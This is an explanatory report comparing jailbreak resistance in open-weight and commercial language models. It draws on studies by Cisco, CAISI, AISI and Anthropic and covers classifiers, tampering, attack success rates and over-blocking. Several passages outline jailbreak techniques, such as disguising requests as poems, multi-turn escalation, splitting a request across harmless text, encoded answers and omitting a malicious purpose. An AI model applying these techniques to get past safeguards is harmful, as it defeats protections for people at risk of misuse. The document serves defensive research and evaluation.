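# Why open-weight and commercial AI models differ in jailbreak vulnerability, and how developers should respond to known weaknesses

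## What are open-weight models, commercial models and jailbreaks?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which fragment of text should come next. The calculation uses billions of learned numbers, called weights. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private, and people use the model through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. Developers train most models of both kinds to decline dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past this training.

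Closed models are often called "commercial models", which is a little misleading because many open-weight developers are also businesses, even though they have given up sole possession of their models' weights. For example, Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the open-weight GLM models, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had revenue of $105 million the year before, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a test report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

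### Open weights and open source

During training, a developer's computers feed a model vast amounts of text and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, the code to run it and enough computing power has a working copy of the model. Running and adapting the largest models takes substantial hardware and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote with the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI.

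News reports often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative's definition requires more than downloadable weights. A developer must also release the code used to train and run the system, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. Most downloadable models don't meet this definition. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licences and without training code, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Swiss model family described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is one of the exceptions. Its developers publish the weights and training code and identify every dataset, all of it public, though users must accept a use policy before downloading. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems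 released with their complete training data, which the Open Source Initiative does not require.

These distinctions matter less for jailbreaks than for science or copyright, because the weights alone are enough to run and change a model. Releasing the weights is also permanent. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again afterward.

Developers and users accept that for good reasons. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several: people can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to its maker, they can adapt it to their own tasks, and the maker cannot change or retire the model they are using. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, requires access to the weights.

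### Safeguards in the model and around it

A newly trained model has no tendency to refuse requests. Developers add one in a later round of training called fine-tuning. People write examples of good answers and rate the model's attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the examples include dangerous requests and the highly rated answer is to decline, the model learns to decline such requests. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse questions about producing biological weapons, according to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Most developers also collect known jailbreaks and train the model to resist them. Bengio and colleagues call the result a cat-and-mouse game, because developers need examples of an attack before they can train a model to resist it.

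Protections of this sort are called model-level safeguards. They are stored in the same file as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so every copy of the model includes them, and anyone who can edit the file can change them. Training a model to decline a question does not by itself remove its knowledge of the answer.

System-level safeguards are the protections that a service's operator puts around the model. The main tool is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, as one layer among several, alongside access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact. OpenAI gives a similar list for its Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers, offline detection and action against attackers. Classifiers make mistakes in both directions.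 In its July 2026 post on bringing Fable 5 back into service, Anthropic conceded that users can sometimes trick its classifiers and said it sets them to block some harmless requests as a margin of safety.

A person using a closed service can't see these parts separately. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that may involve processing before and after the model, and perhaps more than one model. A refusal could have come from any of them. Comparisons between open and closed models therefore tend to compare a whole service, including its safeguards, with model weights alone. CAISI did this deliberately when it tested safeguards. It left the classifiers running on the American models and added none to GLM-5.2, because a user who hosts the Chinese model privately would encounter each model that way. The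 test fairly measures what an attacker would face, but it is a poor measure of which company trained its model to resist jailbreaks better.

### Five kinds of access

Several arrangements fall between a chat app and a model file on the user's own disk. They differ in who can change the filters, see the logs, alter the weights and withdraw the model.

| Access | Change the filters | See the logs | Alter the weights | Withdraw the model |
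|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chat service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Closed API | Developer; customers can add filters of their own | Developer; customers see their own traffic | Developer | Developer |
| Closed model that customers may fine-tune | Developer; customers can add filters of their own | Developer; customers see their own traffic | Developer; customers indirectly, through its fine-tuning service | Developer |
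| Open-weight model hosted by its developer or a third party | Host | Host | Host, for the copy it runs; anyone else, for a copy they download | Host can end its own service; other copies remain |
| Self-hosted copy | User | User | User | Only the user, and only that copy |

The third row shows that keeping a model's weights closed does not guarantee that its protections stay in place. In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies examples, and the developer adjusts and runs a version of the model on its own machines without releasing the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews work in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's trained protections. According to the same review, public weights make the removal far cheaper and irreversible. A developer that discovers a customer's altered version of a closed model can switch it off.

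The fourth row shows why a model's name alone isn't enough to judge its safety. Any number of services can run the same GLM-5.2 weights. Z.ai can add safeguards to the version it hosts, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* explains, but those safeguards disappear when someone runs the weights privately. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers, and warned that tests through Z.ai's API or another host might give different results, especially on safeguards.

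*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that illustrate the last column. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month. A sharing site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies already on other people's machines.

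### Jailbreaks, tampering and success rates

A jailbreak works entirely through what the attacker types or uploads, while tampering changes the model itself. Someone who holds the weights can train the model further on harmful examples or edit its internal workings to suppress refusal (a technique called abliteration). Tampering can add harmful abilities as well as remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a threat to both open and closed models, and tampering as an additional threat to open-weight models.

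Jailbreaks vary enormously in how useful they are to an attacker. One that gets a chatbot to insult its user once is embarrassing, but the attacker could have written the insult unaided. Help with a weapon or a cyberattack is much more useful if it is correct, goes beyond what the attacker could already find, and continues through every step of the task. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks includes the last two conditions, which it calls capability gain and breadth. Its worked example is Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would rate as serious, but the same jailbreak with the same output would rate zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

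A jailbroken model's answers may also be wrong, because some ways of disguising a request from a safeguard make the model less capable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that certain jailbreaks lowered accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied by technique, and Anthropic expects attackers to find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

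Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single reusable techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, which draw out some information in specific circumstances. Testers define "universal" differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) requires highly detailed answers to all of a set of questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A technique that worked on 80% of biology requests would meet the first definition but not the second, so "no universal jailbreak found" can mean different things.

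The 75% in that definition is an attack success rate, or ASR, the standard measure in the field:

ASR = attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour ÷ all attempts

The fraction depends on how evaluators define "attempt" and "obtain", and on which attacks they use. An attempt may be a single message (a single-turn attack) or a whole conversation in which the attacker adapts to the answers (a multi-turn attack). "Obtain" may mean getting any answer at all or only a useful one. CAISI measures compliance and the amount of relevant detail separately, because a jailbroken model may give a long answer that contains nothing useful. In its cyber test, CAISI tries 30 public jailbreaks and reports the result for the one that works best on each model, which is higher than the average for all 30 would be.

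Repeated attempts also make a jailbreak more likely to succeed. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time works at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, but repetition still helps. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some cyber tasks, AISI got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

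### One request, two routes

Suppose that someone asks a hosted chat service to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The first obstacle is an input classifier, which reads the request and blocks it if the purpose is plain. If the attacker has disguised the purpose well enough, the request reaches the model, which may decline because of its training. If the disguise works there too, the model writes an answer, and an output classifier examines that. (Anthropic's newer design merges the two checks. A cheap detector watches the model's internal activity in every exchange, and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier that reads the request and the answer together.)

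If an answer gets past these safeguards, the company still has a record of it. Companies check past traffic with automated tools and human reviewers, as Anthropic describes, and can suspend the account involved. They can also use what they find to adjust the classifiers so that the same jailbreak stops working for everyone.

When a user sends a request to a self-hosted copy of an open-weight model, no classifier checks the input or output unless the user has installed one. The developer may publish a filter with the model, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable. Without a filter, the only safeguard left is the model's own refusal. The user can test it as often as the hardware allows, with no account to lose, and the developer won't know if one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Organisations that host their own models can add filters, and a bank or a hospital would be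 wise to, but these restrain only staff and customers, since whoever runs the servers can remove them.

Someone who runs an open-weight model themselves can also change its weights instead of relying on prompts. For this reason, CAISI describes its results on open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even under a public jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI still warns that a self-hosting user can get around an open-weight model's safeguards, however well they resist prompts.

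A closed model might resist tampering no better than an open-weight model if someone obtained its weights. Its protection comes mostly from the security of the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they expect that a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model too. A high score for resisting jailbreak prompts is therefore no evidence that a model would resist tampering by someone who holds its weights.

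## How large is the gap when attackers can only send prompts?

When attackers can only send prompts, commercial models are harder to jailbreak on average than open-weight ones, mostly because of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But some open-weight models are harder to jailbreak than many commercial ones, and in some tests almost every attack succeeds against a few commercial models.

### Cisco's two studies

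Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, has attacked both open-weight and commercial models, though in separate studies. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, each from a different developer. They first sent every model 1,024 messages, drawn at random from a private collection, with no follow-up. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, pursue 96 malicious aims, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. It adapted to the models' answers and used five strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each attack had worked.

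Six months later, Conley and Chang (2026) ran a similar pair of tests in *Proprietary Problems* on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and roughly 465 multi-turn attacks. The table shows results for all eight open-weight models and seven of the closed ones.

| Model | Weights | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
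| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 18% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | Open | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 6% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 15% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Closed | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | Closed | 24% | 43% |
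| Nova Micro | Closed | 65% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 34% | 8% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time against the open-weight models, and between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time against the closed ones. These ranges largely overlap, but attacks succeeded less often against ten of the 15 closed models than against any open-weight model. The median success rate was 67% for open-weight models and 16% for closed ones. Rates for all nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic were between 11% and 25%, while rates for the six from Google, Amazon and xAI ranged from 8% to 88%.

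The overlap is less surprising because Cisco tested the closed models without the content filters and other controls of finished products, so they had to rely on their training to refuse harmful requests, as open-weight models do. Developers of both kinds of model vary widely in how much effort they put into that training. Chang and colleagues note that Mistral's documentation describes Large 2 as having no moderation mechanisms, and that Meta expects the businesses that build on Llama to add safeguards themselves.

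A model's settings also affect how vulnerable it is. When Conley and Chang turned on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a problem before answering, multi-turn attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 88%. That 45-point drop is nearly as large as the 51-point gap between the median open-weight model and the median closed one.

Even the difference in medians is hard to interpret, because the two studies tested models from different periods with different prompts. Mistral Large 2 dates from July 2024, while the closed group includes Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, so some of the closed models' lead may reflect progress over time. Cisco chose the prompts for the closed models partly because they had succeeded before. Cisco also wrote the attacks, judged whether they succeeded, and sells the kind of protection that both reports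 recommend. These problems don't make the numbers wrong, but nobody outside the company can rerun the tests, because the prompts are private.

Differences in model size also complicate the comparison. Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemma 3 1B did best among the open-weight models because Google puts more emphasis on safety. But it is also by far the smallest of the eight, with about one billion weights to Llama's 70 billion, and may have been too weak to carry out some of the harmful tasks.

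### The same prompts for both kinds of model

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by sending the same prompts to 25 models, 13 closed and 12 open-weight. The researchers disguised 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once, leaving every provider's default safety settings in place. The models gave an unsafe answer 62% of the time. To check that the effect didn't depend on their own skill at writing poems, the researchers had a language model turn 1,200 prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse. The success rate rose from 8% for prose to 43% for verse.

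Bisconti and colleagues conclude that closed models had no systematic advantage. Their own results show one. Sorting the 25 models by whether their weights are public gives these averages:

| Models | Hand-written poems | Benchmark prompts in verse |
|---|---|---|
| 12 open-weight models | 76% | 54% |
| 13 closed models | 49% | 33% |
| The 7 closed models not made by OpenAI or Anthropic | 76% | 57% |

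The last row supports their broader point that the provider matters more than the release policy. Without the six closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the closed group did no better than the open-weight one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 hand-written poems, while GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, gave none.

Three companies had both open-weight and closed models in the tests, which allows a comparison within each company. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models complied with 50% and 65% of the hand-written poems, compared with 10% or less for its closed GPT-5 models. At Mistral, the closed Magistral Medium did worse than two open-weight models in both tests. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max did worse than its open-weight Qwen3-32B on the hand-written poems but better on the converted prompts.

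Even the gap between OpenAI's open and closed models doesn't show that keeping a model's weights private makes it safer. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 differently, or filters in its service may have caught some of the poems. In the larger test, only 9% of prompts jailbroke the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, while at least 34% jailbroke each of the closed models from Google, xAI, Mistral and Alibaba.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger counterexample. It ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models, with the providers' content filters left on. Its jailbreak score, where 100 is best, averages three tests. One uses known manipulative prompts, another hides requests in ciphers, and in the third an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompts.

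One of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 models had the highest score, 99.5, compared with 98.5 for Claude 4.5, 90.2 for GPT-5 and 70.3 for Gemini 3. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, closed models (47.4 to 98.5) and open-weight models (47.8 to 99.5) had almost the same range.

The Qwen3.5 models led only on the jailbreak tests. On a separate group of tests of how models handle harmful content more generally, they had the five lowest scores in the top 20, at 85 to 87, while Claude 4.5 scored 97.0. It would be strange if jailbreaks worked less often on a model than direct requests, so the two groups of tests probably measure different things. Alibaba may have trained Qwen3.5 against the kinds of jailbreak found in public test sets. If so, the models may be less resistant to new jailbreaks than their scores suggest.

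### Why GLM-5.2 refused most requests and also refused nothing

The request can change the result as much as the choice of model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests in CAISI's tests. CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose because many cyber tasks are dual-use, meaning both defenders and attackers need them.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks without that framing, and it never refused. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a public set of exercises in which a model receives a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack, as a security researcher might to show how serious it is. It works as an agent, running tools and acting on the results over as many as 300 messages.

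In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, reached an apparently different conclusion. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

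The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks resembled CAISI's exploit exercises more than CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 seems to react to a stated bad purpose but helps when a request sounds like professional security work.

A single success rate doesn't distinguish between coverage and robustness. Coverage is the range of requests that a model's safeguards are meant to stop, and robustness is how hard it is to get the model to answer something it would normally refuse. In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 was fairly robust, since public jailbreaks rarely got it to comply with the openly malicious requests. But its coverage was poor, so an attacker could get an exploit without a jailbreak by not mentioning the criminal purpose.

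Refusing a wider range of requests also blocks legitimate users. For example, a model that refuses all exploit work can't help the people who need it to fix software. Deniz and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation (−0.39) between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. The difference between Claude and GLM-5.2 partly reflects how each company chose to balance blocking misuse against helping legitimate users, and partly how well each trained its model.

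Other testers have also met little resistance from open-weight models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its evaluations of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on.

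Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they describe their methods as "simple techniques", which could include more than prompting. Like CAISI, they left the closed model's filters on, so their result can't show how much of the difference comes from those filters, which can make a commercial service considerably harder to break.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

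Most published success rates come from sending each prompt once. Because model outputs are partly random, an attacker who resends a failed prompt may succeed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that repetition could raise their figures and list three to five repeats per prompt as future work.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate of Cisco's 15 closed models, at 2.19%. If each of 50 tries independently had that chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts would give

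1 − (1 − 0.0219)^50 ≈ 0.67

An attacker who fails 98% of the time would still have a 67% chance of getting through with enough tries. Against gpt-oss-20b, where 6.35% of attempts succeed, the attacker would reach the same chance after 17 tries. When success is rare, an attacker needs about three times as many attempts against a model that is three times as resistant. The extra attempts matter much more on a hosted service, where the attacker can lose the account, than on a self-hosted copy.

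Cisco's 2.19% figure means that about 44 of 2,006 different prompts worked when each was sent once. The calculation instead assumes that every prompt has a 2.19% chance of working on each try. Perhaps those 44 would work every time and the others never would. In that case, sending a randomly chosen prompt 50 times would succeed 2.19% of the time, the same as sending it once.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. If a tenth of the prompts had a 21.9% chance of success on each try and the rest had none, the average would still be 2.19%, but 50 tries of a randomly chosen prompt would succeed about 10% of the time instead of 67%. For a given average, the more the chance of success varies between prompts, the less repetition helps.

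If the attacker drew 50 different prompts at random from Cisco's collection instead of repeating one, the chance that at least one worked would be close to 67%. But those prompts ask for many different things, so the one that worked might produce hate speech when the attacker wanted malware.

Real attempts also depend on one another because they all target the same model. If its training has taught it to recognise a trick, it will usually recognise a reworded version too, so a run of failures is more likely than the formula implies. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt can be much better than their first. In Cisco's multi-turn test, where the attacker could adapt, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 11.16%. The 67% could therefore be too high or too low, and only a test that repeats its attacks can show which.

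### How testing methods change the rankings

Someone or something has to decide whether each attack worked, and the choice of judge can reorder the models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prompts to each of seven small open-weight models and scored the same answers in several ways. Their simplest judge looked for stock phrases of refusal and counted any other answer of at least 50 characters as a successful attack. They also had a language model read each answer and decide whether it contained usable harmful content, or some harmful content with heavy caveats or gaps. Four of the models show how much this mattered:

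| Model | Phrase-matching judge | AI judge: at least some harmful content | AI judge: usable harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B was more than twice as vulnerable as the older Llama-3-8B according to the phrase-matching judge, but the two were about equal according to the AI judge. This was partly because the phrase-matching judge's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, while the models sometimes typed curly ones. As a result, the judge counted at least 80 refusals as successful attacks, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B.

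The definition of success made an even larger difference. Across all seven models, the AI judge found some harmful content in 29.1% of answers and usable harmful content in 2.6%. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet checked the AI judge against human labels and treat their results as provisional.

Bisconti and colleagues took more care over this. Three AI judges voted on each answer, and five people checked the judging by labelling a sample of 600 answers. But all three judges were open-weight models among the 25 being tested, so each helped to mark its own answers. Some of the rates are also imprecise because they are based on only 20 handwritten poems. For gpt-oss-120b, which ten of the poems jailbroke, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points in either direction.

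The choice of attacks matters as much as the choice of judge. A fixed list of public jailbreaks is easy to run and tests every model the same way, but developers can train their models to resist it. Chang and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and others on 12 defences, many of which stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

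CAISI saw a milder version of this effect when it tested agent hijacking, a related attack that hides instructions in the emails or documents an AI agent reads. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, a difference that public attacks alone would not have revealed.

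Tests that use only single messages can also mislead. In Cisco's figures, single-message attacks succeeded 18% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 34% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, so Gemini looks safer. In conversations, the rates were 73% for Gemini and 8% for Nova. Conley and Chang want developers to publish both numbers. The two kinds of test used different harmful aims, so the difference between their results doesn't reflect only the effect of conversation.

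Finally, an attack's low success rate can reflect a model's limited ability rather than its caution. None of the hand-written poems succeeded against the smallest GPT-5 model, while 5% succeeded against the middle one and 10% against the largest. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to work out the request in a poem. The differences amount to one or two poems, so the pattern could be chance. If the explanation is right, a small model could lose some of its apparent resistance when its developer makes it more capable.

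## Why are some commercial models much harder to jailbreak than others?

Commercial models differ mainly because their developers have put very different amounts of work into safeguards, especially the filters around the model. Most of that work covers a few dangerous subjects, so testers may need hours to jailbreak a model on biological weapons but only minutes on another subject.

### The same weights with and without filters

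The effect of filters is clearest when the same model is attacked with and without them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports this test for two of DeepSeek's open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, but DeepSeek's official service adds a "risk control system" that checks each user's message against a list of sensitive keywords. If a keyword matches, the system sends the question and answer to the DeepSeek-V3 model with 11 written safety rules, and withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation.

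DeepSeek randomly combined 2,232 jailbreak templates with questions from its own safety test, and an AI judge labelled each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection.

| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Rejections, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk controls | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
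| DeepSeek-V3 with risk controls | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

The filters, a keyword list and a second model with a prompt, cut R1's unsafe answers under attack by a factor of 20. That 82-point drop is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst models in Cisco's multi-turn tests. It took R1 from giving far more unsafe answers than any of the closed models to giving fewer than any of them.

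With the filters on, jailbreaks produced fewer unsafe answers than direct questions did, probably because the templates contain conspicuous phrases that trigger the review. An attacker who knew about the filters would avoid those phrases. DeepSeek did not test attacks that adapt this way, so 4.3% is an optimistic estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed. The test also used only sensitive questions, so it didn't measure how often the filters withdraw answers to ordinary ones.

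### What each layer adds

Refusal training alone can be a weak defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic tried a set of jailbreaks on a Claude model, which refused 14% of the attempts by itself and more than 95% with classifiers on.

To build these classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes thousands of example requests and answers of each kind. Software translates and rewords them and wraps some in known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. When a new danger or trick appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples without retraining the main model. The output classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop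 the answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But that version refused a great many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more practical one, which refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. The 95% figure comes from this later version, not the stricter one that people attacked for 3,000 hours.

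Attackers later got around the paired input and output classifiers by scattering a request across harmless-looking text, or by having the model answer in a code that made no sense without the question. The successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore reads the question and answer together. It flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. Attackers had found 13 serious flaws in the older design in 695,000 attempts.

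This looks like an improvement, but the numbers are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty results show what paid volunteers can do in dozens of hours each, and a skilled team may do better.

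Layers of defense help most when they fail on different attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if the same disguises get past both.

Researchers disagree about how well probes, which are detectors that monitor a model's internal activity and need little compute, meet this condition. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, warns in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that probes make a service's defences more alike because they depend on the same internal activity as the model they guard. Anthropic's researchers found that scores from a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier caught more jailbreaks. Both could be right, since Anthropic compared probes with other classifiers,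 while Gleave's concern also covers an attack that misleads the model and its probe together.

If Gleave could use only one layer of defense, he would monitor the text of the model's reasoning, because in his experience a jailbroken model usually still describes the harmful task there. A hosted service can check this text even while hiding it from the user.

Rerouting limits what an attacker gains from a blocked request. When Fable 5's classifiers flag certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the service can send them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also sells Fable 5's underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, to a small group of approved organisations. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development, while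 Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because of the rerouting.

The remaining layers work after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to help it detect complex attacks and new jailbreaks, CMOtech UK reports. A classifier has only moments to check a request, but a later review can connect several requests that each looked harmless. Retention is a problem for customers with confidential data. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative for businesses, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says this option protects customers as effectively as keeping no data would, while still letting the company police misuse.

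Account bans should make repeated attempts expensive, but Gleave considers them weak currently. Anthropic blocks accounts from China, yet he says everyone he knows there has an Anthropic account, because resellers make it easy to get around bans. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which attackers would lose each time an account is banned, so that honest users don't have to prove their identity.

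### The safety margin

A classifier's developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the service blocks it. Anthropic's safety margin consists of the probably harmless requests it chooses to block.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, while allowing benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, low-risk dual use, includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow most of these requests, but the classifiers block a large fraction of them, along with some benign requests that resemble them.

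The margin also protects against mild jailbreaks, which make a request look slightly safer than it is. If the classifier blocks only requests that look clearly harmful, a mild jailbreak can get a harmful one through. With a wide margin, the same jailbreak gets the attacker only something that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category. People can easily disagree about what counts as a jailbreak, because a user may have beaten the classifier without getting anything dangerous.

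Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small error rate blocks a lot of innocent users. In a hypothetical example, a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a wide margin, its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and blocks 2% of the harmless ones. With a narrow margin, it catches 95% and blocks 0.5%.

| Invented example | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
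|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 | 19,980 |

With the wide margin, fewer than one in 20 blocked requests is harmful. Widening the margin stopped 40 more harmful requests but also blocked 14,985 more harmless ones, or about 375 for each harmful request stopped. That could be a good trade for stopping requests about weapons that could kill thousands, but a terrible one for stopping requests about insults.

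Rerouting makes these mistakes less serious, because the user still gets an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic says rerouting happens in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with trust based AI access*. Some cases are silly. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and passed it to Opus 4.8.

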